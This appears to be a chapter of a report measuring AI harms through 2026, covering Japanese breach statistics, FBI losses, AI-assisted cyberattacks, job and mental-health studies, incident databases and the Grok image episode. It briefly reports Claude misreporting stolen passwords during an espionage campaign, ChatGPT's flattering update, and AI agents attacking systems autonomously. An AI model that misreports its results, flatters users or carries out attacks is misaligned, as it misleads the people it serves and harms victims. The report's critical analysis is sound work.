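Japan has published much more detailed figures. Companies there must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovery. The Commission released preliminary statistics for the first time this autumn, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The counts below come from the Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access").

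| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports of leaks affecting more than 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

Reports rose from fewer than 200 a month in spring, or fewer than 7 a day, to about 52 a day in early October. That is roughly an eightfold rise, or ninefold based on the exact spring counts.

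The size of the rise depends heavily on the starting point. Japan received 1,256 such reports in all of fiscal 2025, or 3.4 a day, which would make the October rate 15 times as high. But *Cybersecurity 2025* (Kudo, Konno and Inukai, 2025) gives 1,087 for a single quarter of fiscal 2024, or about 12 a day, which would make the October rate only 4.4 times as high. The counting rules may have differed, but "eightfold" is not a precise measurement.

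A new legal duty cannot explain the jump, because companies already had to report leaks in spring. But they may have become more willing to report them. On 7 October, in the middle of the 16 days, the Commission published *大規模な漏えい等事案を踏まえた対応について* (2026), a public alert about large-scale leaks. Some companies may have responded by checking their systems, or by reporting cases they would otherwise have kept quiet. In 24% of the October reports, the company did not yet know how many people the leak affected, compared with 6% in spring. Companies may have been reporting on weaker suspicions, but the share had already reached 19% in September, before the alert.

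Shared suppliers make the count even harder to interpret. The Commission warns in its notes that when a company hands its data to a supplier, both may report the same event. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that an attack on 13 November on KARTE, a service run by the Japanese company Plaid, led to data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that one attack would produce more reports than Japan received between April and mid-October.

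Far less than that could explain the October jump. At September's rate, 16 days would have brought about 160 reports, which leaves about 670 unexplained. A single incident at a supplier with 670 clients could account for all of them if each client filed a report. The Commission's table does not show how many reports trace to the same supplier.

Still, a survey that counts cases differently provides evidence of a real rise. MM Research Institute found fewer than 10 breaches a month at cloud-based business services until this summer and 52 in November, out of 237 breaches of all kinds. That total is far below 2,200, so the firm cannot have counted every KARTE client separately. Breaches at suppliers therefore seem to have risen at least fivefold.

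Several reports can describe the same attack, so the number of reports may be a poor count of attacks. It may still give a fair idea of how many institutions were affected, which matters because an attack that exposes the customers of 2,200 companies has much greater reach than an attack on one company.

The evidence about AI's role is much weaker. *Double Trouble* says that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of attackers using AI tools, but does not explain how anyone established this. The Commission's table covers all unauthorised access, whether or not AI was involved.

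### Losses reported to the FBI

Americans and others who report cybercrime to the FBI also state how much money they lost. The totals that the Forecasting Research Institute cites, US$10.3 billion for 2022 and nearly US$21 billion for 2025, imply an average annual growth rate of

(21 / 10.3)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 27%.

A doubling in three years sounds like the effect of a new technology. But the FBI's own annual reports put the losses at about US$3.5 billion in 2019, which gives a growth rate for the previous three years of

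(10.3 / 3.5)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 43%.

Losses therefore grew faster in percentage terms before ChatGPT's release than after it, although the later dollar increase was larger (about US$10.7 billion, compared with US$6.8 billion).

The slowdown in the growth of losses does not show that AI made no difference. The earlier period included the pandemic, when much of life moved online, and a boom in cryptocurrency scams. Without AI, growth might have slowed much more than it did. Had losses kept growing at the earlier rate of 43% a year, they would have reached about US$30 billion in 2025, but the US$9 billion difference is not evidence that AI prevented crime. The figures show only that the doubling of losses since 2022 does not prove AI was the cause.

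Most of the losses that victims report to the FBI come from fraud, such as fake investments, rather than from attacks like those in Japan. The ransomware figures leave out lost business and the cost of repairs, and many victims never report anything. A large rise in hacking might therefore barely change the total.

The 2026 figures will include the autumn. Another year of 27% growth would bring losses to about US$27 billion, which is within the range of LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, so only a much higher figure would suggest that something had changed.

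### Tracing attacks to AI

In a survey of 500 IT decision-makers in British organisations, 25% said they had experienced an AI-driven attack, up from 12% in 2025, according to CIR Magazine's *UK firms report rise in AI-driven cyber attacks*. With 500 respondents, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But a company that finds its files locked usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code, so the answers may partly reflect how much the respondents had read about AI.

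Forensic traces are better evidence. Investigators have found prompts, the instructions given to an AI model, inside malicious software. An attack's speed can also suggest that a model was used. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that in an attack the security company Sysdig named JadePuffer, an AI agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and continued. The ransom demand included a bitcoin address that the model may have made up, and the attacker had not encrypted the data in a way that allowed recovery. Frameworks such as Artex also leave recognisable patterns. Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026) reports that the FBI has published some of these patterns, along with 102 internet addresses.

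This method mostly catches careless attackers. Martin reports that today's frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but that the NCSC expects this could change if their makers prioritise stealth. Analysts also told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new malware for each target, which makes it harder to recognise a group by its tools. So the number of attacks with AI traces could fall even as attackers use AI more. And a trace of AI use can't establish whether the attack would have happened without AI.

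AI companies can see how attackers use their models because they have records of what customers ask for. Anthropic has published misuse reports since 2025. The best known describes GTG-1002, a group that used Claude for espionage and that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state. According to *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, a summary by the security company Palo Alto Networks, AI mapped the targets' systems, exploited flaws, moved through networks and analysed what it found. Anthropic said that the group tried to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. It also found that Claude had sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, a detail that victims could not have supplied.

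However, a company sees only its own customers, and it decides which cases to publish. The number of cases also depends on how hard the company looks, so a rise in reports may just reflect a bigger investigation team. The largest gap is in open-weight models, whose developers have no such records. The NCSC says the attackers behind the autumn rise mostly combined frameworks with cheap open models or bought access from illegal resellers. Misuse reports from the leading American companies would miss much of this activity.

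Their reports may still be useful for judging individual attackers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, concludes that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates how dangerous the attacker is. A beginner with AI may use an expert's techniques, so a rise in sophisticated attacks doesn't necessarily mean that more experts have turned to crime.

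Comparing different causes of data leaks comes closer to measuring what would have happened without AI than traces or misuse reports, which cannot measure it. If AI helps with hacking but does not affect another cause of leaks, the trend in that other cause shows roughly how reports of hacking would have changed anyway. Japan could easily make this comparison. Wrongful acts such as unauthorised access made up only about a fifth of its breach reports in the first half of fiscal 2025, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Other leaks have causes such as misaddressed letters. Suppose that reports of hacking rose eightfold in October and reports of misaddressed letters doubled. AI does not make people misaddress letters, so the doubling would probably reflect more diligent reporting, and the remaining rise in hacking would be fourfold.

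The October release covers only unauthorised access, so outsiders cannot yet do this calculation. Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* (2026) reports that the yearly total for all causes fell from 21,007 to 19,417 in fiscal 2025, but the yearly totals end six months too early.

A cruder comparison is possible with data from the telecoms company Verizon, which Mishcon de Reya cites. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Whatever happened to the total, breaches of this type grew about 1.8 times relative to all others:

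(0.31 / 0.69) ÷ (0.20 / 0.80) ≈ 1.8.

Tests show some of AI's clearest gains in exploiting flaws, so the shift is consistent with AI changing crime but does not prove it. AI also helps criminals steal passwords by writing convincing messages, so it affects both methods being compared. Criminals may have moved from one method to the other without attacking more often. An event unrelated to AI can also produce the same pattern, as the leak of the National Security Agency's hacking tools did in 2017.

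### How severe the attacks have been

None of the autumn's warnings or statistics describes an AI-assisted attack that killed anyone or cost close to US$1 billion, the property-damage threshold in California's SB 53. LEAP and the Delphi study use a threshold of US$100 billion, almost five times the losses from all cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2025. No attack attributed to AI has done as much damage as NotPetya.

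The Japanese leaks affected a very large number of people but were apparently not severe. They exposed 260 million personal records in about six months, which is more than twice the country's population because the same person can appear in several leaks. The total harm would reach US$100 billion only if the average loss per exposed record were about US$385. Even then, the harm would come from some 2,000 reported breaches rather than a single catastrophe, and AI would have caused only part of it.

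The absence of a catastrophe this autumn is weak evidence about the future, because even a decade without one would be consistent with a wide range of annual risks.

### What good practice can stop

None of the weaknesses that NCSC officials saw attackers exploit was new, and the officials wrote that established good practice could prevent nearly everything they had seen. If they are right, the autumn's damage came mainly from AI finding old weaknesses faster, and defenders already know how to fix most of them.

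But many organisations have left those mistakes uncorrected for years, and until recently they often escaped attack because attackers had limited time. In a case the security company CrowdStrike described at a conference, someone used an AI agent against a healthcare organisation in Argentina, giving it only rudimentary instructions. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's software handled database requests. When searching for flaws takes attackers so little time, they can try small hospitals and town councils that nobody would have bothered with before.

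The officials' judgement also covers only attacks they know about. Noisy attacks on badly defended organisations are the easiest to notice, so the officials might have missed quiet intrusions into well-defended ones.

It also doesn't cover the strongest models. Johnson quotes a CrowdStrike analyst who said many attackers were using older models with safeguards that are easy to overcome. If open-weight models match GPT-6.2 Astra in about six months, good security practice will require people or systems that can detect and shut out an intruder within hours.

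Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the dry brush. Organisations that replace their neglected systems, whether before or after an attack, may end up safer than they were. Hospitals that cannot afford to replace their equipment would remain exposed, and attacks on hospitals are among the more likely ways for cybercrime to kill people.

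## Population data on jobs and mental health

AI could harm the jobs or mental health of millions of people without any single disaster. A graduate whose job applications get no reply cannot know whether AI had anything to do with it, and a family can rarely tell whether months of talking to a chatbot made a relative ill. So researchers look for these harms in data on whole populations, such as payrolls, government registers, health records and chat logs.

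### How researchers score jobs

No official statistic records whether someone lost a job because of AI. Economists instead score each occupation for its *exposure* to AI, meaning how much of its work AI could do or speed up. A widely used score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), by Eloundou and colleagues. For each occupation's tasks, listed in a US government database, they rated whether a language model could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering the quality. A task counts as 1 if the model could save that much time on its own, and as 0.5 if it would need extra software. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four counted as 1 and two as 0.5, scores (4 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.5.

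Researchers rank the occupations by score and usually divide them into fifths. Software developers and receptionists rank high, and construction workers rank low.

This kind of score describes what AI could do, whether or not any employer uses it. Anthropic's Economic Index measures actual use by counting the requests to Claude that relate to each occupation. It also separates requests in which a person hands over a task from those in which the person and the model work on it together.

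Researchers then compare exposed and less exposed jobs before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If employment falls by 5% in exposed occupations and grows by 3% in the others, the estimated effect of exposure is the difference, 8 percentage points. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that employment in the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Most disputes about AI and jobs concern this assumption, because exposed jobs also tend to pay better, need more education and be easier to do from home.

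### Young workers in American payrolls

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They followed the same firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026.

They found no mass displacement. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. The youngest workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11%, while in the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. Exposed jobs therefore employ fewer young people than if they had kept pace:

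0.89 / 1.10 − 1 ≈ −19%.

The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell because firms hired fewer of them, not because of layoffs. Young workers in these jobs left or lost them less often than before, and this rate fell at least as much as in the least exposed jobs. Employment also fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, while it held steady or grew where people mostly work with the model. This link with automation is weaker among older workers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider the pattern their most direct evidence about how AI might be responsible.

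They also checked whether other differences between occupations could explain the gap. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, using data from firms with records since 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
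| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not statistically significant |

Comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap. If AI replaces the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, this comparison removes part of the effect being measured. But if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, or demand for them fell for some other reason, the smaller figure is closer to the part of the gap that AI caused.

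The two groups had also diverged before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020, when office workers could keep working from home, and have since lost about 30. About 13 of those 30 points reversed the pandemic gain. But that gain was already gone by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and exposed jobs kept falling behind for more than three years afterward.

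ADP's clients are also not typical of the country's employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP records but 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey. The survey result is compatible with no gap. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points) and differ most in education, health and public administration. The decline is therefore much better established for young office workers than for young workers in general.

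### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could check which employers had adopted AI. Statistics Denmark sent their survey to workers' official digital mailboxes and linked the answers to monthly records of earnings and hours. In late 2024 they had answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, office clerks, journalists and teachers.

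Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay instead of levels and found that chatbots had effects close to zero on earnings and hours. They could rule out average effects above 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Even people who used chatbots daily, or who said they saved over an hour a day, had no detectable gain or loss. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools earned about 9% more than comparable workers who had neither used chatbots nor been encouraged to, but they had earned that much more before ChatGPT existed.

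Work did change in other ways. Some people took on new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written, and chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other employed Danes, but too few people moved to change the average.

Early-career employment in AI-exposed occupations also fell in Denmark. But it did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at other workplaces, and the two groups did not differ in whom they hired or lost. If chatbots were already replacing young workers, one would expect the decline to appear first at firms that use them. This is the strongest evidence against attributing the American gap to AI.

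Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison between firms isn't conclusive, because it cannot detect a change that affects all firms equally. If every employer hires fewer trainees because it expects AI to do their work soon, hiring falls equally at firms that use AI and firms that don't, and the difference between them stays at zero. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this but think such effects have been small, partly because the 11 occupations they studied continued to account for about 20% of all hours worked and earnings in Denmark.

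### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks whether the mix of occupations in the United States is changing unusually fast. It measures the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix. If AI were replacing programmers or clerks on a large scale, that share should rise faster than it did during earlier waves of technology.

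Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the lab's first report, which found broad stability in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of jobs was changing slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, but this began before ChatGPT's release. An update that Fortune (2026) covered in February also found "stability, not major disruption at an economy-wide level".

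### Why the studies disagree

The American payroll study and the Yale tracking can both be right, because young workers are a small group. People aged 22 to 25 hold less than 10% of the jobs in the ADP sample, and about 57% of those jobs were in the exposed occupations in 2022. A 21-point gap in that group amounts to less than

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 1.2%

of all jobs. A measure that covers workers of every age would hardly register it.

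Unemployment rates by occupation leave out graduates who have never had a job, because official surveys classify unemployed people by their last job. The Stanford research institute SIEPR reports that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. The slightly smaller rise among the most exposed doesn't rule out an effect of AI on graduate hiring. Exposed graduates may also be losing their jobs more often, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of this from California.

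Interest rates are the main rival explanation for the fall in hiring. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and firms usually hire less when borrowing costs more. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* mentions a study in which job advertisements for exposed occupations started falling in 2022. Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the payroll study's result, but the adjustment relies on a measure built from data before 2020 that mostly reflects industries producing goods, so it may capture little of what happened in offices. The timing is a better argument against this explanation, since rates later stabilised and fell while the gap kept growing.

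The Danish null result also can't rule out an effect in 2026, because its records stop in December 2024. At that time, most people used AI as a chatbot and few could give it a day's work to do. Since then, the American gap has widened and AI agents have become much more capable.

Together, the studies give good evidence that employers in fields exposed to AI are hiring fewer young people, and good evidence against large job losses across the economy up to mid-2026. It is still unclear how much of the fall in hiring is due to AI. The data show nothing like the predicted mass loss of white-collar jobs, but official statistics might not reveal one quickly.

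### How many jobs the unemployment rate can miss

The newest American figures, released on 4 December, show that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment still fell from 4.1% to 4.0% because the labour force (people with a job or looking for one) shrank by about 178,000.

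Neither change is large enough to mean much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note* gives a margin of error of about 122,000 for a monthly change in payroll jobs, at 90% confidence. The true November figure could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 128,000 jobs to a gain of 116,000, a range that includes what the analysts had expected.

The margin is wider for unemployment, which comes from a separate survey of about 60,000 households. In an example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate*, the rate had to change by at least 0.21 percentage points in September 2025 for the change to be statistically significant. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) gives 6.9 million unemployed people for this November, which implies a labour force of

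6.9 million / 0.040 ≈ 172 million,

and 0.21% of that is about 360,000. So around 360,000 people could lose their jobs and start looking for new ones within a month, and the change in the headline rate could still look like chance. The technical note gives a margin of 425,000 unemployed people, but for an unemployment rate of about 6%, at which sampling error is larger. Scaled down to 4%, it comes to about 350,000.

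If the true increase were 360,000 people, sampling error would push the estimate below the significance threshold about half the time. For a 90% chance of a significant result, the true increase would have to be about 0.37 percentage points, or 640,000 people.

A real rise in unemployment is easier to detect over several months than over one. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* (2026) recommends looking for a sustained rise of at least 0.3 percentage points over three months, which is about 520,000 people, or 170,000 a month. Between January 2024 and March 2026, only two monthly changes were statistically significant, although unemployment rose noticeably over the period. The survey has also become slightly less precise because fewer households respond.

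Some job losses would never appear in the unemployment rate. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so if everyone who lost a job immediately stopped looking, the rate would hardly move. The payroll survey would still show a large net loss. But both measures track only net changes, and American employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in an ordinary month. AI could eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs without affecting the totals if other employers were hiring enough people to offset the losses. Rainey notes that investment in AI helped manufacturing add 13,000 jobs in November.

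The labour force reportedly fell by 1 million over the past year, but much of this fall may come from revised population estimates rather than from such hidden losses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics made the revision this year, and it alone lowered the share of people in the labour force by 0.4 percentage points, or about 1.1 million people at the current population.

Job losses as large as the gap among young workers can go unnoticed in the headline figures. If the whole country had followed the ADP sample, which is doubtful, the gap would amount to fewer than 50,000 missing jobs a month since November 2022. That loss would be too gradual to detect in the monthly unemployment rate.

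### Signs of distress in chat logs

Chatbot companies hold the largest source of data on mental health. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. Its staff worked with clinicians to define the signs, then searched conversations for them.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
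|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

By February 2026 ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users. If the shares had stayed the same, the first two numbers would have been 630,000 and 1.35 million. The shares may well have changed, because OpenAI has since replaced the models and had already altered their replies to people in distress.

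These products are large enough to alarm anyone, and they are not counts of people whom AI has harmed. Many users would have been in distress anyway. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of those periods lasted six weeks, the share of adults with a plan at any given time would be

1.4% × 6 / 52 ≈ 0.16%,

almost exactly OpenAI's figure. The match proves nothing, since the six weeks are invented, ChatGPT's users live all over the world and many people would never tell a chatbot about such a plan. It does show that 0.15% could be an ordinary rate of suicidal planning in a very large population.

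Rare conditions are also hard to count. Suppose that 0.05% of users had suicidal plans and that the software found all of them, but also wrongly flagged one in every thousand other users. It would flag about 0.15% of users, and two-thirds of them would be false alarms. OpenAI warned that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations could greatly change the results.

The figures also do not measure how the conversations affected people. A user would be counted the same way whether the chatbot persuaded them to call a crisis line, made no difference, or encouraged a delusion. Adding the weekly figures together could count the same person many times.

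By these estimates, more than a million people a week discuss suicidal plans with one company's product, so even a small change in how it replies could help or harm many people.

### Trials of chatbots and mental health

Trials can measure the average effect of chatbots on people. The most encouraging result comes from Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use Therabot for four weeks, and the others went on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression, and anxiety symptoms fell by an average of 31% among users with anxiety. Both improvements were clearly larger than those in the waiting-list group.

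A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people who know they are getting no treatment may improve less than they would with any kind of attention. The developers had also trained Therabot on dialogues written by specialists, and staff watched its messages for safety. The trial is evidence that a carefully supervised chatbot can help, but it is weak evidence about people who use a general-purpose chatbot on their own.

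Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to use ordinary ChatGPT by text or voice, and for personal or other topics, over four weeks. People who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to the chatbot more, although headlines presented the result as harm from chatbots. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not measure the overall effect of having one.

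Later in 2025, Kirk and colleagues reported trials with 3,532 people in which they varied how strongly an AI system sought a relationship with its users. Over a month, users came to enjoy the relationship-seeking versions less but showed growing signs of attachment to them. Regular use over that period brought no discernible benefit to mental or social health. This conflicts with advertising that presents AI companions as a cure for loneliness, but it isn't evidence of widespread damage.

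None of these trials could detect a rare, severe harm. Even if none of 3,532 participants developed psychosis, the true risk could still be as high as about 0.085% (3 / 3,532) at 95% confidence. Among 900 million users, that would be more than 750,000 people. Trials also tend to exclude the people at greatest risk, for good ethical reasons.

### Health records and surveys

Severe cases are more likely to turn up in psychiatric records. In a 2026 study, Olsen and colleagues searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients in one Danish region for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have been harmful, most often by reinforcing delusions. Other patients seemed to have benefited, for example by using a chatbot for company or to understand their illness.

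The 38 cases are about 0.07% of the patients, which matches OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania only by coincidence. OpenAI counted signs of illness among all its users in a week, while Olsen and colleagues counted possible harm among people who were already patients, over almost three years. Their count is probably too low, because a chatbot appears in the notes only if the patient brings it up or the clinician asks. But it may also include people whose delusions would have become just as severe without a chatbot, such as a patient who once believed that the television was sending him messages and now believes that ChatGPT is.

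Surveys cover more people but make it harder to establish cause and effect. Perlis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 21,000 American adults and found that daily users of generative AI had roughly 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Depressed people may turn to chatbots for help, or spend more time online in general, and a survey at a single point in time can't distinguish these explanations from harm caused by AI.

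There is good evidence that chatbots can worsen some people's mental illness, but the evidence on how often this happens is poor. No published figure supports the claim that AI has raised the rate of mental illness in any country, though a modest rise would be undetectable in nearly all of the data.

### How soon a sharp worsening would show

Both kinds of harm can grow while researchers wait for data. The table gives the approximate delay between an event and the first usable figures.

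| Source | Delay | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment and payroll surveys | Three weeks | Small or gradual losses, and the cause |
| ADP payroll records | Two months | Workers outside ADP's clients |
| Danish survey linked to registers | 15 months | Changes that affect all firms alike |
| Chat logs | Days, but only for the company | What happens to users offline |
| US emergency department visits | Days | Whether the patient used a chatbot |
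| US death records | Several months | Whether the person used a chatbot |
| Searches of psychiatric notes | Months to years | People who never see a psychiatrist |

A harm that doubled every six months would grow to about 1.3 times its original size by the time it appeared in the ADP records, and to nearly six times by the time it appeared in the Danish registers. The ADP payroll data are now published more regularly, in a dashboard that Fortune (2026) describes as having monthly figures for 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. A wave of layoffs would appear there and in the official surveys within a month or two. A slow fall in hiring takes much longer to confirm, and economists still disagree about the cause of the one that apparently began three and a half years ago.

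Statistics on suicide, the worst mental health outcome, are precise because death records cover everyone instead of a sample. About 49,000 Americans died by suicide in 2023, or some 4,100 a month. By chance alone, the totals for two months would differ by no more than about 150 deaths 90% of the time. A sudden 10% rise would therefore stand out once coroners had finished their work, but the records would not show whether chatbots were involved.

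A company can also alter its chatbot for everyone overnight, whereas employers need months to reorganise jobs around a new tool. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulses. It began withdrawing the update three days later, after users complained. No official statistic could have isolated the effect of those few days. OpenAI might have been able to do so using its own logs. If chatbot companies regularly published weekly rates of distress among their users, with an unchanged method, outsiders could at least see a sudden jump and ask what caused it.

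## Incident databases and individual cases

Population statistics can miss an event that harms one company or a few families, but a newspaper, a court or a company's security blog may still record it. Three public collections gather these accounts. They are a poor guide to how often AI does harm, but some of their cases are documented almost hour by hour.

### How the collections work

Editors at the AI Incident Database read news reports and public submissions. They give an event a number if someone alleges that an AI system was involved in harm or a near miss. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, after 148 additions in three months. All additions count equally, though one concerns an AI system that skipped or misread graduates' names at a college ceremony in Arizona and another concerns an AI targeting system reportedly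 implicated in a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school.

Grading these events takes extra work, and much of it has not been done. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that only 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents had labels from a scheme that separates harm that has occurred from harm that might occur.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much bigger, largely automated monitor that scans 150,000 news sources. Language models classify the events it finds, according to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an "incident" as an event in which AI has done harm and a "hazard" as one in which it could. At the start of December 2026, OECD's *AIM* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, some 2,500 more than in mid-September. That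 is about 33 new entries a day, compared with fewer than two a day in the AI Incident Database.

Many of these entries describe events in which no one was harmed. Of 17 entries dated 1 or 2 December, nine were hazards, and seven of those were warnings from officials, regulators or public figures. When Elon Musk said AI might wipe out humanity, the monitor listed the statement as a hazard with the harm type "Physical (death)". Old events can also reappear as new entries. For example, a December entry describes Anthropic's US$1.5 billion settlement with authors, which dates from 2025.

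The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its cases from the AI Incident Database, so its count is not independent of that database's. It classifies the cases by cause, type of risk and severity. About half of recent incidents involve systems that generate images, voices or video. The share of incidents in the top risk level of the European Union's AI Act has risen every year since 2022, reaching 4% in 2025. But that level covers uses the law considers unacceptable, which do not necessarily do the most damage.

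### What a rising count can mean

The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Globaia, which cites Stanford's AI Index. TechRound (2026) gives 346 for 2025 from the same database. Neither figure is final, because editors keep adding incidents to past years (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025).

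A yearly count is the product of four things:

uses of AI × harmful events per use × share that the press reports × share that editors add.

If the use of AI triples in a year, the risk per use halves, and journalists become twice as likely to report an incident, the number of reported incidents triples (3 × 0.5 × 2), although total harm rises by only half. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025. With that much growth in use, reported incidents could easily rise fourfold while the risk per user falls.

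Editors' choices also affect which incidents are recorded. Of the 25 entries about political influence that Atherton lists for May to July, 14 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million inhabitants. Atherton had become curious about the country's election coverage and worked backwards through the local news. At least 70 of the 148 additions describe events from before May, including one from 2020. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

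The OECD partly corrects for press interest by measuring incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news. They seem to be getting more media attention, but their share has fallen. This doesn't show that AI is becoming safer, because a surge in stories about AI companies' stock prices would also lower the share.

A better denominator depends on the type of harm. For robotaxis it is the distance driven, and American regulators require companies to report crashes, so the count does not depend on press coverage. For chatbots it is the number of conversations, which only the companies know. Incidents per mile or per conversation would show whether AI is becoming safer to use. Measuring whether society as a whole is suffering more harm would require a complete count of incidents, weighted by severity, which none of the three collections provides.

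### Three million images

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot Grok would edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to undress them or put them in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

The Center did not look at 3 million images. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted from 29 December to 8 January and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts: 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 were likely to show children. Scaling up gives

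12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

and, for children,

101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300.

If the sample was random, the first figure has very little sampling error, with a 95% interval of about 2.97 to 3.03 million. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 images, and its interval is about 19,000 to 28,000.

Deciding what counts as "sexualised" introduces more uncertainty than the sampling does. The New York Times (2026) ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, checked some by hand and estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. That is 200,000 a day, compared with the Center's 273,000, which also includes men and children. In a separate sample, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of images.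 It also found people who appeared to be 18 or younger in 2% of images, but that figure is not comparable with the Center's 0.5% because it includes images that were not sexual.

The estimate of three million images also does not measure the number of victims, because one person can appear in hundreds of images and other images may show nobody real. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center did not assess whether the people shown had consented.

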